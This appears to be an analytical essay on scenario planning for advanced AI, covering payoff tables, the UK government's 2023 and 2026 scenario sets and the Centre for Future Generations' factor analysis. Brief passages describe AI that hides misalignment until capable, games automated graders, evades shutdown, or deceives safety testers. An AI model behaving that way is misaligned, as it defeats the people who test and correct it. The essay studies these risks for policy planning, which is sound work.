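| Hierarchist | Over 2.5°C, consumption per person falls | 1.5°C, growth of 1.5% a year | Slower growth than necessary |
| Individualist | Over 2.5°C, the economy may collapse | 2.5°C, consumption per person collapses | 0.5°C, growth above 2% a year |

The utopias on the diagonal look good partly because Janssen tuned each policy in the world that suits it. Some of the failures also result more from his rules than from the climate. The individualist policy raises investment whenever growth falls below 2% a year, which leaves people with less to consume. This helps explain why consumption collapses even in the hierarchists' world, where climate damage is moderate.

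TARGETS gave a similar pattern in far more detail. De Vries, Rotmans and colleagues (1997), in *Global Change*, compared the runs on 21 indicators, from life expectancy to the price of water. In what they call the "egalitarian nightmare", which combines rapid growth with a fragile world, there are serious food and water shortages by 2050. In the "individualist regret", which combines excessive caution with a robust world, climate change is hardly noticeable, but people are poorer and live shorter lives than in the egalitarians' own utopia. They concluded that governments that promote growth should heed environmentalists' warnings.

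In *Uncertainty and risk*, Rotmans and de Vries (1997) call the utopias implausible and the mismatches more plausible, because policy and reality are usually at odds to some extent. The same warning is useful for AI planners, who could easily write one scenario for each developer's worldview and make that developer right in it. The resulting set would include only the utopias.

Policy-makers in these runs never notice that they are wrong. Janssen (2002) criticises this in *A Future of Surprises* and lets policy change once observations differ enough from expectations. Without learning, an individualist policy in the egalitarians' world leads to more than 4°C of warming. With learning, the policy lasts until 2030, its replacement phases out fossil fuels around 2050, and warming in 2100 is about 1°C lower. If policy-makers ignore some of the evidence, they change course 20 years later and warming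 is only 0.5°C lower.

Learning also depends on when the evidence arrives. In one of his 1995 experiments, Janssen assumed that an unrelated cooling effect hid part of the warming until 2050. Decision-makers who started as individualists in a fragile world changed their minds only after 2050, which made both warming and economic damage worse. An AI developer would be in a similar position if misaligned systems behaved well until they became very capable, as Anthropic warned they might.

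### An AI example with invented numbers

In this example, a developer has nearly finished a powerful new model and can release it fast, release it in stages with tests in between, or halt. Alignment may be easy, moderate or hard, much as in Anthropic's three cases. The payoffs below are invented to show how the method works. Higher is better, and −100 stands for a catastrophe.

The table also gives the numbers that each rule needs. Maximin uses the worst result in each row. Minimax regret uses the regret of each action, which is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same state. If alignment is easy, for example, the best available result is 10, so a developer that halts and gets 2 has a regret of 8. Under this rule, the developer chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

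| | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast release | 10 | 2 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 7 | 6 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Halt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The developer halts under both rules, but the rules can disagree. Suppose staged release were worth 50 instead of 7 if alignment is easy, perhaps because the model would help to cure several diseases. Halting would then have a regret of 48, more than the 40 for staged release, so minimax regret would favour staged release. Maximin would still favour halting, because it depends only on each option's worst cell.

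Now suppose the planners return to the original numbers but delete the "hard" column because they consider it far-fetched. The worst results become 2 for fast release, 6 for staged release and 2 for halting. The largest regrets, in the same order, become 4, 3 and 8. Staged release is then the best choice under both rules.

Next, the planners restore "hard" and add a column for a different danger, that a careless rival will take the lead if this developer stops:

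| | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Careless rival | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast release | 10 | 2 | −100 | −20 | −100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 7 | 6 | −40 | −30 | −40 | 40 |
| Halt | 2 | 3 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 80 |

Staged release wins under both rules again, since halting can now end in catastrophe too.

TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, includes another rule, which goes back to Laplace and treats all states as equally likely if nothing is known about them. In this example it leads to the same three choices: halt, release in stages, and release in stages again. The choice of columns therefore matters more here than the choice of rule. A planner who finds a hard alignment problem implausible, or never thinks of the rival, has largely settled the answer before applying any rule. Maximin is especially sensitive to which columns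 are included, because one terrible cell can rule out an action however unlikely its column is.

### How likely "hard" has to be

A developer that is willing to use probabilities can work out how likely "hard" must be before halting beats staged release. Take the original three columns, let *p* be the probability of "hard", and split the rest equally, so that "easy" and "moderate" each have a probability of (1 − *p*)/2. The average results, weighted by probability, are:

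- Staged release: (7 + 6)(1 − *p*)/2 − 40*p* = 6.5 − 46.5*p*
- Halt: (2 + 3)(1 − *p*)/2 + 0*p* = 2.5 − 2.5*p*

Halting and staged release have the same average when 4 = 44*p*, so the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%. Halting is better at higher probabilities, and staged release is better at lower ones. Fast release averages 6 − 106*p*, which is lower than the average for staged release at every value of *p*.

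A developer that assigns "hard" a 5% probability would therefore release in stages, because that averages 4.2 compared with 2.4 for halting. Under maximin, it would halt.

Forecasters only need to agree on whether the probability that alignment is hard is above the break-even figure of 9%, which is easier than agreeing on the probability itself. Two experts who put it at 15% and 60% disagree a great deal about AI but should agree about this decision. An expert who puts it at 5% should disagree with both of them.

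The careless rival can change the answer here too. If "hard" has a probability of 20%, well above the break-even point, and whatever is left after "hard" and the rival is again split equally between "easy" and "moderate", staged release becomes better than halting once the rival's probability exceeds about 7%.

### Objections to the table

Every payoff contains a value judgement about how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay, and whose losses count. If staged release in the "hard" column scored −400 instead of −40, the break-even probability would fall from 9% to about 1%. A company might also count its own bankruptcy, and so score halting when alignment is easy at −50 instead of 2. Both maximin and minimax regret would then favour staged release in the three-column table. The public might not care about the bankruptcy, as long as it could buy a similar product from another company.

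Planners can't eliminate these judgements, but they can make them visible by publishing one table for the company and another for the public, and reporting how much each number can change before a different action becomes best. People may still agree about what to do even if they disagree about the size of a catastrophe.

A harder problem is that actions can affect which state comes about. In Costanza's stories, for example, scientists perfect fusion in 2012 in Star Trek but only discover it in 2015 in Big Government, so the two cells in the "optimists are right" column describe slightly different worlds. With AI, a developer might learn from a staged release how to align its next system, and a fast release might push rivals to hurry.

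Careful wording solves part of this problem. Whether a careless rival takes the lead depends on what the developer does, but the statement "a careless rival would take the lead if this developer stopped" can be true or false before the developer acts, even if the developer never stops. That statement can therefore be used as a column.

Otherwise, planners can give each row its own probabilities. Suppose "hard" means that nobody has solved alignment by the time the most capable system is in use. If its probability is 12% in both rows, halting scores higher than staged release, at 2.2 to 0.9. But if the lessons of a staged release would cut the probability to 6% in that row, staged release scores higher, at 3.7 to 2.2. Separate probabilities don't help with maximin, which uses no probabilities, or with minimax regret, which compares actions within the same column and so means little when the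 action helps to determine the column.

The table also has only one decision-maker, while several developers act at once. The climate models had the same limitation. Janssen started with one decision-maker for the whole world, then used 50 with different views, but averaged their preferences into one global policy. AI developers have no common policy, and each one's result depends on what the others do.

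Planners can respond by treating the other developers as players who make their own choices. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) discusses equilibrium in games that several players play against nature at once. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only its own action.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment is hard and that two developers must each choose between staged release and halting. If both halt, each gets 0. If both release, each gets −40. If only one halts, catastrophe is no less likely and the one that halted also loses its influence, so it gets −50 while the other gets −40. Both halting and both releasing are equilibria, because a developer that released alone would drop from 0 to −40 and one that halted alone would drop from −40 to −50. Each developer would therefore halt if it could trust the other to do the same.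 A table that treats the rival's choice as just another column doesn't show this, so it leaves out the case for an agreement that each side can verify.

Larger games soon become unmanageable. With five developers, three possible actions each and four states of the world, the table has 972 cells, and each cell needs a payoff for every developer. Nobody outside a company knows its payoffs well. Planners can shrink the table by treating all the rivals as one player, but then they cannot represent a case in which some rivals would join a halt and others would not. In practice they have to pick a few combinations and work through those in detail.

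## Building a scenario set from uncertain factors

In the last section's example, the choice of columns in a payoff table mattered more than the rule for choosing between actions. Planners who build a scenario set make the same choice from many more candidates. They start with a list of factors, combine the factors' values into possible futures, discard some, and write up a few of the rest.

### From two factors to many

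The quickest way to build a scenario set is to use a two-by-two matrix. Planners pick the two factors that seem most important, take two contrasting values of each, and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. For AI, they might pick how fast capabilities grow (rapidly or gradually) and who develops the most advanced systems (one dominant developer or several rivals). The matrix resembles Costanza's table of environmental futures, but his rows were policies a society could choose, whereas here both factors are uncertain.

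Four scenarios are easy to remember, and any two of them differ in at least one important way. But the matrix leaves other factors open. Fast progress with several rivals could come with or without a solution to alignment, and with or without an international treaty. Whoever writes that scenario has to choose among these possibilities, and readers may not know that a choice was made.

Morphological analysis makes the other factors explicit. Planners list every combination of factor values, then remove those that make no sense. The number of combinations before any are removed is the product of the number of values each factor can take. Three factors with two, three and four values give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, five yes-or-no factors give 32, and nine give 512.

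Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, which is a lot to judge one by one, so planners usually check pairs of values for consistency instead. If two values can't hold together, they drop every combination that contains both. One forbidden pair removes a quarter of all combinations, because half contain the first value and half of those contain the second. Nine factors make 36 pairs of factors with four pairs of values each, so planners need 144 judgements instead of 512. With five factors, checking pairs takes more judgements than checking whole combinations (40 instead of 32), but a pair is still easier to think about than a whole future. A check on pairs can miss a conflict that arises only when three values are combined. Checking every triplet for nine factors would take 672 judgements, more than there are combinations.

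Kilian, Ventura and Bailey were early to apply this approach to advanced AI. For their work from 2022 and 2023, they surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of different developments. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations have since used the approach to build whole scenario sets.

### The UK's five scenarios of 2023

UK officials built their first scenario set quickly so that it would be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how they began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI will improve itself and whether supply chains will stay global. They grouped these into five factors: capability, access (including who owns the systems and what limits their supply), safety, use and global cooperation.

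The officials then chose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, it can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals. The officials called this simplification unrealistically binary, and added detail back when they wrote the stories.

Two ends for each of five factors make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team tested each end against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help identify five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The final scenarios have scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

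| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The vote was for diverse and interesting futures, and the five scenarios it selected don't always match the combinations that experts in the workshops found most coherent. The experts thought that low capability fits best with open access and poor safety, because open-source developers catch up when the big companies stall, and because a wide variety of weaker systems is hard to regulate. AI Disappoints instead combines low capability with controlled access and fairly good safety. The experts also thought that high capability fits best with controlled access, but Unpredictable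 Advanced AI has the top score on both capability and openness. This doesn't make either scenario impossible, and a set that contained only the best-fitting combinations might have told officials little that they didn't expect.

No scenario scores above 3 on global cooperation, although half of the 32 combinations have cooperation at its high end. The experts thought that high cooperation goes with better safety and wider use, which suggests a largely benign future. The team had decided to leave out such scenarios because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need new policies, and the scenarios had to assume that the UK government introduced none. Officials could then add a policy and see what difference it made. The team accepted that it was implausible for the government to introduce no new policies until 2030.

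### The revision of June 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the assumption of no UK policy action but has six factors, because the team separated job losses from AI use. Each factor now has a five-point scale with a description of both ends. The scores are relative to what the team thinks plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than today's and writes nearly all code.

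The team also sorted the scenarios into three capability trajectories. In the first, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues and AI matches most people at most such tasks. In the third, progress takes off and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The table gives the scores from the scenarios' own headings:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
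|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six factors with two ends each would give 64 combinations, and six with five values each would give 15,625. The method chapter reports 32 combinations, a shortlist of 13 and a vote for the 2023 set, but no count, shortlist or vote for the new one. For the revision, the team reviewed the old factors, decided that they still captured the main uncertainties, rewrote the evidence and then rewrote the stories. The number of scenarios stayed at five because the team merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth, partly to give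 a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

This helps departments that already use the old set, since most of the themes carry over. It also means that, as far as the chapter records, the 19 combinations eliminated in 2023 were not reconsidered, although AI had changed a great deal in the meantime.

The merger also narrowed the range of scenarios. The 2023 set had two scenarios with capability at 5, one with safety at 1 and one with safety at 4. Now the only scenario with very capable AI has the worst security, so an official can't compare a take-off that goes badly with one that stays mostly safe. The 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI also combined the highest capability with low use, whereas the new scenarios with more capable AI all have adoption at 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes higher capability will drive higher adoption,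 and that laws, culture or limited access could prevent this.

The Augmented Growth scenario seems to break the rule against UK policy action. In it, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, and could hardly establish standards without a policy. An official who wants to know what the UK would gain by joining such an agreement therefore first needs to change the scenario so that the UK hasn't already joined.

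### Nine yes-or-no factors

The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis because it handles more factors than a two-axis framework, and because Norway had used it to plan security policy. Its team first identified 25 factors that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. (The published lists name only 22.) It then cut these to nine that seemed as causally independent of each other as possible:

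| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, even if nobody uses them for it |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
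| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open weights | Anybody can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
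| Escalating rivalry | The US and China have both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict advanced models |

The team rejected some factors as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effect on other factors. One example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of chips and make an arms race more likely. It rejected others as "downstream", meaning that they mostly follow from factors already on the list.

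The team put job losses in the downstream group because it thought they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK's revised set has a counterexample in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, two scenarios that both score 3 on capability. Labour displacement is 2 in the first, because firms mostly use AI to help their workers, and 4 in the second, because firms mostly use it to replace them.

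The upstream group includes a sudden take-off, which the Centre for Future Generations defines as a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team thought this would mostly raise the chance of misalignment. It would also leave governments hardly any time to react, so a planner who works on emergency powers, for example, would probably want it among the nine. RAND's review treats the speed of take-off as one of three questions that divide the experts.

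### Four rules and 210 combinations

Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations discarded those that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it printed four rules:

| Values that the rule forbids together | Combinations it removes on its own | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | 128 | Misalignment is a smaller risk when AI is less capable |
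| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | 64 | The first two can't both be true without an agreement |
| Powerful open weights, no guardrails (as printed) | 128 | Misuse is more relevant to policy |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated research | 128 | AI would probably not become such a security priority without it |

Some combinations break more than one rule, so the numbers can't simply be added up. It is easier to count what survives, because the factors fall into four groups and no rule connects one group to another:

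- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have 8 combinations. If research is automated, the other two can take any value, which gives 4. If it isn't, alignment has to be "yes" and rivalry "no", which gives 1. That leaves 5.
- Front-runner, US lead and safety agreement have 8 combinations, and the rules forbid 1 of them. That leaves 7.
- Open weights and guardrails have 4 combinations, and the rules forbid 1. That leaves 3.
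- No rule mentions useful agents, so both values remain.

The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

**Front-runners.** This rule comes closest to pure logic. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone else, it is at least a year ahead of Chinese developers, so the US lead isn't narrow. The exception for a safety agreement makes sense because the front-runner could then be an international consortium, with American and Chinese developers close together behind it. Checking the values in pairs would have missed this clash, since any two of the three can hold together.

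However, the explanation printed with the rule reverses the definition, describing a narrow lead as one of at least a year. Under that definition, the rule would discard a plausible world in which one American company is far ahead of everyone and there is no treaty. The team almost certainly meant the definition in the list of factors.

Even then, the rule removes one possibility that involves no contradiction. If a Chinese developer is a year ahead, the leading American developer is behind, so it counts as having a lead of less than a year. The rule discards this world unless there is a safety agreement. The Government Office for Science takes the possibility more seriously, and suggests in its outlook for Slow Burn that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the US.

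**Alignment.** The reason given for this rule doesn't support it. If alignment hardly matters when AI is less capable, it would be natural to leave the factor open in those worlds, but the rule keeps only the worlds in which somebody has solved alignment. All 42 remaining combinations without automated research therefore include a method for aligning systems whose work people can no longer judge. It would be odd for every slow world to have such a method, and the Centre's own slow scenario, Plateau, doesn't seem to, because developers there struggle with models that trick their automated graders instead of learning the task. The team may have ignored the factor in slow worlds, in which case this flaw matters little.

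A more serious question is whether misalignment really matters so little without automated research. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, AI speeds up AI research but doesn't fully automate it. Operators still sometimes lose control of their systems, and rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown. (The comparison is rough, because a threefold speed-up would already count as "yes" for the Centre.)

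The team's rule on rivalry confuses what AI can do with what governments believe it will do. A government that starts a huge AI project is acting on a forecast that may be wrong. The rule removes every world in which the US and China race for a decisive advantage and the technology then falls short of their expectations. Rotmans and de Vries thought mismatches of this kind, between policy and reality, were more plausible than their utopias.

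In Plateau, talk of an arms race fades once policymakers conclude that AI won't give either side a decisive military edge. That could happen, but only if both governments read the evidence correctly and trust that the other has done the same. A planner might well want to know whether a safety plan would survive a race that continued out of habit or suspicion.

Only one of the four rules, the one on front-runners, rules out a contradiction. Applying that rule alone would have left 448 combinations. Stricter checks could also have removed more. For example, 84 of the 210 remaining combinations pair automated AI research with a lack of useful agents, so AI can triple the speed of research but can't reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. This is barely possible, since AI does best in fields like coding where a computer can check the answer. Removing these combinations would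 leave 126, still far too many to write up.

### Open weights that cause no disaster

One of the four rules excludes scenarios that combine powerful open-weight models with no large-scale misuse. The Centre for Future Generations left this combination out because scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely".

The printed code contradicts this explanation. It discards the pair open weights = 1 and guardrails = 0, meaning that guardrails are too weak to prevent large-scale misuse. This rule would remove the misuse case and keep the harmless one. The PDF edition, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), can't settle the matter because it presents only the narratives and refers readers to the website for the method. The narratives include open weights with large-scale misuse, so the explanation is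 probably right and the code a slip. The count is 210 either way, since both versions remove one of the four pairs.

Neither version quite expresses what the team wanted, though. The guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, and these could be well or badly protected regardless of how much damage criminals did with open models.

Plateau has two endings, and open models matter in both. In "A Bright Winter", AI progress stalls. Open alternatives keep prices low, and communities adapt older or smaller models to their own languages and needs. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a company called OmniAI releases the weights of a model that rivals the best closed one. It withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent, and adds protections against malicious retraining. Outsiders soon build their own software, and a research collective breaks the protections by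 December 2027. Criminals then automate their hacking and attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments with ransomware. The US, the EU and China hastily ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

So the set does contain harmless open models, but the narrative describes them as older or smaller. Plateau has no harmless open model at the frontier. Some of the older models might still count as powerful under the Centre's definition. The Centre puts the largest training run of 2024 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and in Plateau the largest run initially grows 2.5 times a year. The leading developer would therefore pass 10²⁷ operations within about a year, and by 2029 a model of that size would be quite old. A fixed threshold can't distinguish the release of an outdated model from the release of one that matches the frontier.

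*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists among its takeaways that open-weight models support innovation and prevent the concentration of power, but require robust defences against misuse. The scenarios illustrate both points, but they provide no evidence that the defences are needed, because the team decided in advance to leave out the case in which powerful open models do no large-scale harm. The advice may still be good, and better cyber defences would be useful even if no open model ever caused a disaster. But a reader of the "Decentralised Mayhem" scenario may take the danger for a result of the exercise, when the team deliberately assumed it.

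The omission matters most to someone deciding whether to restrict open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allowing frontier-level open models is worth −30 if people misuse them on a large scale and +10 if they don't, and that a ban is worth 0 in both cases. Someone who sees only the misuse case will choose the ban, because allowing the models is better only in the omitted case. When both cases are included, the choice depends on *p*, the probability of large-scale misuse. Allowing the models is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p* on average, so it beats the ban if *p* is below 25%.

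The UK's sets have a similar gap, although officials reached it through checks, votes and rewriting. The two 2023 scenarios with the most open access have poor safety (1 and 2), and so does Open Frontier, the only such scenario in the 2026 set, with a security score of 2. This agreement between the sets is not evidence that openness leads to harm, because one team chose the pattern deliberately and the other was looking for futures that would challenge policymakers.

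The Centre for Future Generations can reply that it made the set to warn people, so leaving out harmless outcomes doesn't make it biased. That seems a good defence if readers use the set to prepare for misuse, for example by protecting hospitals from ransomware. It works less well if they use it to decide what to forbid, because that decision also has to take ordinary, harmless use into account.

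### From 210 combinations to five stories

The largest cut came after the rules had been applied, when the Centre for Future Generations sorted the remaining combinations into groups that seemed to describe similar worlds and asked which groups were "must-haves". It writes that it had no fixed target, but it expected about ten scenarios, wanted no more than ten, and ended up with ten. If the 210 combinations left by the rules are the right starting point, each group represents 21 of them on average.

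The team's example is a story of competition between the US and China in which AI research is automated, the US has a narrow lead, and there is no treaty. If the story also includes escalating rivalry, 12 of the 210 combinations fit it. The team then asked whether differences in the other factors, such as open weights or scalable alignment, would change the story enough to affect decisions. If not, it merged them into other scenarios.

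Someone who works on AI safety would probably say that alignment changes this story completely. It is solved in 6 of the 12 combinations and unsolved in the other 6. If it is solved, the winner of the race gets a system that does what the winner wants, so who wins matters a great deal. If it isn't, the winner may lose control of its own system, and both governments have a reason to slow down. A diplomat mainly worried about an invasion of Taiwan might see the solved and unsolved cases as two versions of one future. Both people would be right for their own purposes, so no procedure could have produced the ten groups without somebody deciding what the set was for.

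The team also revised the ten groups. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested that it could instead settle into long-term hostility between blocs, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each. The team revised an ending of the Take-off scenario to include more developers in more countries because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had released strong open models. Several stories began the same way, so the team gave them a common opening and had them split at a decisive event. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

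At this stage, the team brought back factors it had rejected. For example, China's invasion of Taiwan, which wasn't among the nine, interrupts the growth of computing power in the ending called "Hot War". The team also added figures for each scenario, such as how fast the largest training run grows (from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 in Take-off, before a gradual slowdown). It chose the figures to match the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but don't show that any of them is likely.

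In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations introduces its five finished scenarios with a two-by-two matrix, based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. The matrix is much simpler than the 512 combinations the team started from, but it works as a guide to scenarios written with all nine factors in mind, and a minister with twenty minutes can use it. The next section discusses whether five scenarios are enough.

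The Centre for Future Generations defends the procedure by saying it wanted a set that policymakers would read, and it concedes that the grouping lost some nuanced variations. It offers its account as a transparent record and doesn't claim that anyone could repeat the method and get the same result. This is a reasonable position, and the account is transparent enough to be checked. Nobody could have counted the 210 or found the error in the code if the rules had not been published.

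But policymakers can have a short set and still know what is missing from it. The team could add a one-page list of the kinds of future it discarded, marking each as impossible, implausible or less useful for its purpose. Planners could then ignore the impossible ones, argue about the implausible ones, and put back the less useful ones if their own purpose differed, as it would for an official drafting a law on open weights.

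## How much a small set can cover

If somebody claims that a scenario set covers the future of AI, the claim could mean three quite different things.

Full coverage could mean that a set contains every combination of its factors' values, but no small set does. The UK's 2023 scenarios use five factors. Even if each factor has only two values, the five scenarios cover 5 of 32 combinations, or about 16%. The 2026 scenarios use six factors with five-point scales, so they cover 5 of 15,625 combinations, or about 0.03%.

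Coverage could mean that every pair of values from two different factors appears together in at least one scenario. For example, high capability would appear with strong security in one scenario and with weak security in another.

Coverage could also mean that the set contains every future that matters to a decision. Nobody can check this, because it depends partly on factors that nobody has thought of. Counting can settle claims about combinations and pairs, but only for the factors on the planners' list. The Government Office for Science warns in its 2026 report that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how much people use AI. But the report treats trust as part of adoption rather than as a separate factor, so counting the combinations in its scenario set can't show how well the set explores trust.

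### Covering every pair

Software testers have a similar problem. A program with 20 on-off settings has more than a million combinations, too many to try. But many faults appear whenever two settings have particular values, whatever the other settings are. Testers therefore often use a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings at least once.

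Planners can do the same with scenarios. Five factors with two values each make 10 pairs of factors, and each of those has four pairs of values, so there are 40 pairs of values to cover. A single scenario contains 10 of them. Four scenarios might therefore seem enough, but it takes six. This list works for the UK's 2023 factors:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
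| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | High | Low | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| 4 | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| 5 | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| 6 | Low | Low | High | High | High |

Pick any two columns, and all four combinations of low and high appear somewhere.

Five scenarios can't cover all 40 pairs. For every pair to be covered, each value of a factor would have to appear in at least two scenarios, because it has to appear with both values of every other factor. Each factor would then have one value that appears in three scenarios and a rarer value that appears in two. The rarer values of any two factors have to appear together, so the two scenarios that contain one must overlap with the two that contain the other. They can't be the same two scenarios, or the rarer value of one factor would never appear with the more common value of the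 other. Four factors can satisfy these conditions, for example if their rarer values appear in scenarios 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 5, but five factors can't. Five scenarios can cover at most 38 of the 40 pairs.

Six scenarios can cover every pair of values for up to ten two-valued factors. Six would be enough for the Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no factors, if every pair were possible. Covering every triplet of values for just five two-valued factors takes ten scenarios.

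Planners can also reduce the number of scenarios they need by ruling out pairs. Suppose they decide that high capability can't occur with low use or with high cooperation. Five scenarios can then cover all 38 remaining pairs.

What planners rule out deserves a close look, because a few doubtful judgements can make a short set look complete. Both judgements in this example are doubtful. The Government Office for Science accepts that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption. It also says in its evidence annex that high capability could drive an arms race but could "also mobilise cooperation".

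### The take-off scenario in the 2026 set

The six factors in the 2026 UK set form 15 pairs. Each factor has a five-point scale, so each pair has 25 possible combinations of scores, for a total of 375. A scenario covers one combination per pair, or 15 in all, so five scenarios can cover at most 75, or 20% of the total. The UK set reaches this maximum because no two of its scenarios have the same score on more than one factor. Covering all 375 combinations would take 25 carefully chosen scenarios.

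This test is stricter than most planners need, since a policy that works when adoption is 4 will probably also work when it is 5. An easier test counts scores of 1 and 2 as low and scores of 4 and 5 as high, and ignores 3. That leaves 60 pairs of values. The UK set covers 34 of them, and six scenarios could cover all 60.

The gaps matter most for very capable AI. Take-Off is the only scenario with high capability, and it also has restricted access, weak security, high adoption, high labour displacement and weak cooperation. An official who compares it with the other scenarios can't tell which of these differences makes a policy fail, a problem statisticians call confounding.

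For example, suppose the UK plans to test the leading AI systems before anyone lets them run critical services. The plan has a good chance in Augmented Growth, where allies share safety standards. It fails in Take-Off because the US government gets the best systems first and gives its allies only limited access several months later, while everyone rushes to use them because of the arms race. The leading system is also so good at deception that it would probably pass the tests anyway.

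The first reason comes from racing and the second from capability. An international agreement might rescue the plan if racing is the main obstacle, but if deception is, the testers need better methods with or without an agreement. The set has no scenario in which AI takes off while governments cooperate, so an official can't see how the plan would do without the race.

Transformation Economy doesn't show a race without a take-off, so it doesn't fill this gap. It has less capable AI than Take-Off and the same cooperation score, 1, but its section on cooperation is about countries like the UK depending on foreign technology and losing bargaining power. Take-Off describes an arms race as tense as the Cold War. Because the same score stands for two different situations, counting pairs of scores makes the set look easier to compare than it is.

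The Government Office for Science says that the real future will include elements of each scenario. An official could therefore usefully imagine the capability from Take-Off combined with the cooperation from Augmented Growth. But the Office says in the same report that the uncertainties "will interact in unpredictable ways". If so, the official can't work out the combination by adding up its parts, and somebody has to think it through as a separate scenario.

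Low coverage also limits what planners can conclude from themes that recur across a set. For example, the 2026 report says there are barriers to adoption "in all futures", but that phrase covers only the five futures the team wrote. The report also finds rapid and extensive adoption in most futures, partly because the team generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption.

### Why planners still write few scenarios

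Turning a row of a covering array into a scenario requires explaining how its values came about and what life is like under them. The five UK narratives fill 16 pages, so at that length 25 would fill about 80. A policy team that spent an hour on each would need more than three working days to get through them.

Even five scenarios can be too many for some users. The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning by assuming that AI would be highly capable and keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That seems reasonable for a health service that wants to prepare for big changes. But adoption scores 4, 5 and 4 in these scenarios, so none of the three covers low adoption, even though the department kept adoption as one of its uncertainties. The department may have restored some of the variation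 by redefining adoption to suit health care and extending each scenario further into the future.

A covering array also gives every pair of values equal weight. Planners know that some pairs would hardly affect any decision, while others would worry a minister. The experts who helped to build the 2023 set used this kind of knowledge, which a covering array lacks, when they voted for diverse and interesting futures.

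Planners could combine the two approaches by publishing a few full stories with a longer table of combinations in the back. A policy team would work through the stories first. It could then spend a few minutes on each row of the table and write a story only for a row in which its policy seemed likely to fail. In the testing example, the row with high capability and strong cooperation would be an obvious candidate.

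### Cross-impact balances

A simple consistency check treats a pair of values as either possible or impossible. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, also considers how strongly factors push each other towards particular values. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe it as evaluating every combination and keeping those that fit the influences analysts have estimated.

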